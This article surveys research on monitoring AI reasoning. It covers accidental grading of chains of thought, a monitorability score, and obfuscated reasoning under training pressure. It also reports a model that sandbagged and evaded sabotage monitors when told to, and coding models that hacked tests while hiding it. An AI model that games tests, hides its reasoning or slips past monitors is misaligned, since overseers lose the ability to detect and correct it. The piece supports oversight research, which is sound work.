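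In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of training. OpenAI then built a system to detect when graders had seen the reasoning, scanned its past runs, and found that this had happened during parts of several recent models' training. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood, which assessed them in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

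OpenAI had two reasons to think this did little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. The reviewer at Redwood wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is that the training suppressed rare statements. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected attempts the model wrote that it wanted power, and that the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 attempts in a million, too few to show up in an average. But the run may have been so large that even so few penalties taught the model to stop writing such things. Redwood put the chance that this had happened at perhaps 3%. If it had, a monitor might still catch harmful actions as well as before, but researchers would have lost a sign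 that the model had bad goals.

The developers' policies differ more than their accidents do. OpenAI has committed not to directly optimise the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. According to Redwood, Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its risk assessments, so preserving it was not a top priority. DeepSeek chose to grade R1's reasoning for harmlessness. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

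### A score for monitorability

OpenAI's reassurance about its own exposures rests partly on a score from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). A monitor reads a model's output, reasoning or both, and predicts whether some property is present, such as a reward hack. The score is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR},$$

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of hacks that the monitor flags, and TNR, the true-negative rate, is the share of clean attempts that it passes. A monitor that flags 90% of hacks and passes 80% of clean attempts scores 0.72. Tossing a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything or nothing scores 0. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here, because if only 2% of attempts contain a hack, a monitor that never flags anything is right 98% of the time.

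The score depends on the monitor as well as the model, so comparisons between models must use the same monitor. OpenAI computed it on 13 evaluations of three types. Some plant a hint or make another change and test whether the monitor can tell that it affected the answer, as in the faithfulness tests. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, which experts list in advance, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a property of the output that researchers can measure independently. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides most of the datasets and the code for the score.

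A monitor with access to the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than one that saw only actions and outputs. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. But monitorability was very low on a test of whether a model's reasoning shows that it is telling users what they want to hear.

OpenAI also tracked the score through two of its large reinforcement learning runs. It rose early and then changed little. In a separate comparison of models of different sizes, a small model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a large model that reasoned briefly. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation. This result is less certain because OpenAI trained only one model of each size and the medium one did not fit the trend.

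The researchers also asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?", a test relevant to confessions. A monitor improved more when it could read the new chain of thought that preceded each reply than when it saw only the reply, so the models' private reasoning revealed more than the explanations they gave.

### Reasoning that nobody grades

Both of OpenAI's runs suggest that a developer can preserve readable reasoning by not grading it. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that reasoning can become obfuscated even when the monitor used in the reward sees only the output. The paper gives two causes and proposes a countermeasure for each. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and produce safe-looking reasoning too. Second, the output depends on the text before it, so safe-looking reasoning can make a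 safe output more likely, and training then reinforces both. GRPO, for example, gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, including the tokens of a chain of thought that no grader read.

The KL penalty, a routine training setting that discourages a model from moving away from a reference copy of itself, may also matter. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these. During reinforcement learning the models learned to exploit them anyway. The model trained with a KL penalty ended up hacking with reasoning that did not match its output, while the reasoning of the model trained without one did match. A possible explanation is that the reference copy would rarely write about breaking the rule, so the penalty discouraged such sentences. But this compares only two runs, and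 the researchers present it as a small follow-up.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), by contrast, found that reinforcement learning on answers a program can check may raise monitorability even though the reward does not target it. The paper links the increase mainly to the model settling on a narrower range of responses. Very hard training tasks brought almost no gain in monitorability, and allowing longer responses in training could shrink the gain even when the model's answers improved. These results fit the early rise that OpenAI saw, but suggest it may not last as developers move to harder tasks and longer reasoning.

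### Less need to write, more control over the writing

Readable reasoning is useful to a monitor only if the model needs the written steps, or at least tends to write them, and cannot reshape them at will. Researchers have begun to measure how far each condition holds.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, tested whether models can control how they write their reasoning. It used over 13,000 tasks that pair an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it all in lowercase. Controllability, the share of chains of thought that comply, ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 models. The models often wrote that they were failing to follow the instruction and then kept failing. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

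Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning. Longer reasoning and more post-training were associated with less control, and one 7-billion-parameter open model's control score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. OpenAI considered the low level of control good news, but warned that it did not know the cause or whether control would stay low.

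Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its reasoning, as can training on text that other models wrote. This does not strictly contradict the March report, because "can increase" allows for runs in which control falls. The March trend came from a small model that practised only mathematics. Training rewards a general assistant for following all kinds of instructions, and that habit might extend to instructions about its reasoning. This explanation is a guess, but the November result means that more reinforcement learning does not in itself prevent a model from gaining control over its reasoning.

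The same November report found that models need the written steps less as pretraining improves. Its measure of pretraining is perplexity,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token of some real text before seeing it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity could solve more without a chain of thought, and some changes to the architecture had the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for a strong correlation and asks all the leading developers to publish their own figures.

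This trend is harder to stop than an accidental exposure, because a developer can repair a faulty grader, whereas pretraining is meant to lower perplexity. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, since a model that could work silently may still write out its steps, and one that could disguise its reasoning may never do so. It nevertheless concludes that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) similarly concludes from UK AISI's tests of unreleased frontier models that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

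### Lower scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a widely used model, states that it is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In the system card's comparison of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 60.9% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Even a monitor with access to everything, including the actions, did significantly worse on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths.

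In tests that instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on some sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that the risk is greatest on tasks that need little reasoning.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If those flags depend partly on what the model writes in its reasoning, a lower count is weaker evidence of alignment for a model that writes down less of its reasoning. Tests of behaviour alone do not have this problem, and OpenAI concludes that it needs ways of checking alignment besides reading the chain of thought.

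The company does not believe that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Some critics pointed instead to Astra's architecture, a looped transformer, which passes data through some of the same layers more than once and so does more computation before writing each token. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about the effect on Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

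### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

If reasoning can become less readable when nobody grades it, a developer might try to train for readability. Rewarding reasoning that a monitor approves of would bring back the original problem. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead base the reward on how well the chain of thought predicts the model's own output, which requires no monitor.

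For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ chains of thought $z_1,\ldots,z_n$, each followed by an output $o_i$. The reward for attempt $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\Big)\right],$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens and $p$ is the probability that the model itself assigns to the output. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own chain of thought with how likely it is, on average, after all the chains of thought for that prompt. Averaged over many attempts, it estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is the amount that reading the one reduces uncertainty about the other.

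Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task, and in one of them it plans to special-case the tests and does so. The resulting program has a probability of 0.8 after that plan, and of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the honest plans in the other three attempts. The average is 0.25, so the bracket is $\log(0.8/0.25) \approx 1.16$. If all four chains of thought had been "I will write the function now", the program would have been equally likely after each, and the bracket would be 0. The reward therefore favours stating the plan, whether or not the plan is good.

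Two further rules limit how the model can earn this reward. Under the first, all attempts above the 75th percentile of their group receive the same reward, so training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. The second keeps the output that follows a given chain of thought close to what the original model would have produced. Without it, the model could raise the reward by giving words private meanings that help it predict its own output but do not help a reader.

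Anwar and colleagues tried the method on models whose reasoning they had first made less informative. One was an open model with about 120 billion parameters that they had trained to reason briefly. Another language model rated the completeness and clarity of its reasoning from 0 to 4. The training for brevity had lowered its average score on a set of hard science questions from 3.794 to 3.480. The new training recovered 56.3% of that loss, or about 0.18 points, while keeping 80.2% of the savings in length. It recovered 23.6% of the loss on competition mathematics, which the new training had not covered.

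The more informative experiment started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to hack programming tests without revealing it in its reasoning. The table shows averages over several runs for the two trained versions.

| Model | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks that the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informative reasoning only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
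| With the limit on outputs | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

This training did not use the monitor. Multiplying the averages as in OpenAI's score gives about 0.01 for the starting model, 0.44 without the limit on outputs and 0.36 with it. By that measure the unrestricted version is easier to monitor, but it is also worse at programming, since about two-thirds of its programs apparently neither worked nor hacked the tests. With the limit, the model wrote more than four times as many correct programs as before, but the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the model's remaining hacks.

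Hacking itself became much rarer, although the reward does not refer to it. According to Anwar and colleagues, reasoning can become more informative either because the model reveals what it was going to do anyway or because it reasons differently and so behaves differently. The fall in hacking means that a good part of the change must have come from the model reasoning differently.

The method also helped models whose reasoning had not been degraded. In a later summary, also titled *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses and that the final answer depended more on the reasoning. In the experiment on brief reasoning, the training did not meaningfully change the model's control over its chain of thought, once they accounted for length. This matters because clearer reasoning would be less useful for monitoring if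 the model could also manipulate it more easily.

However, reasoning can be informative about the output without being honest about its causes. "I will recommend rejecting this applicant" predicts the recommendation perfectly, but it can omit that the applicant's name was the deciding factor. The reward encourages the model to include this only if it helps predict the output. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, shows that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, partly because a monitor may fail to extract the information available.

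Including a monitor in the reward need not make a model harder to monitor, if the model is rewarded when the monitor is right. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, by contrast, the model was rewarded when the monitor found nothing. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests three training methods, including reinforcement learning with rewards based on monitoring. All three generally raised measured monitorability, by amounts that varied with the model and the monitor. But the paper's two scores support different conclusions on some tasks.

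### Wrong steps and admissions

Grading steps and penalising admissions both mark down parts of what a model writes, but grading steps carries less risk because the model is more likely to need the text being graded. A model can leave out an admission that its program special-cases the tests, and the program will still pass them. A wrong calculation in the middle of a hard problem is harder to leave out because later steps use its result. To write the correct calculation there, the model usually has to do it correctly.

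The effect of rewarding or penalising reasoning also depends on the other rewards in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists a Google DeepMind paper whose title, *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, fits the cases here. On most mathematics problems, a reward for sound steps is aligned with a reward for right answers. Cancelling the sixes in 36/64, for example, gives a wrong answer, so the answer key and the step grader both discourage it. A penalty for admitting a hack is in conflict with the reward for passing the tests, because hacking a test earns full marks.

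The distinction weakens when a model can find the answer without writing out steps, because it can then show the grader sound steps that it did not use. Better pretraining lets models do more without written steps, so grading steps for correctness should become riskier as models improve, even if the grader never makes a mistake.

Some sentences are also both a wrong step and an admission. A model that has tested a few small cases might write, "I can't prove this, so I will assume that the pattern continues." This deserves no credit as a step in a proof, but a reader needs to know that the model is making the assumption. Penalising the sentence in the chain of thought teaches the model either to prove the claim or to stop mentioning the gap, and if the proof is beyond the model's ability, it can only do the second. A developer can reduce this risk by grading the presented solution, where an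 unproved assumption should lose marks, and leaving the private reasoning ungraded. Grading the solution can still affect the reasoning indirectly, but it does not directly penalise the admission there.

This comparison rests mostly on argument rather than direct tests. OpenAI's 2025 experiment penalised signs of misconduct, while the experiments with step rewards measured answers and the quality of the working, not whether a monitor could still detect cheating. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, grade the chain-of-thought steps of only one, and compare how often each copy cheats and how often a monitor detects it.
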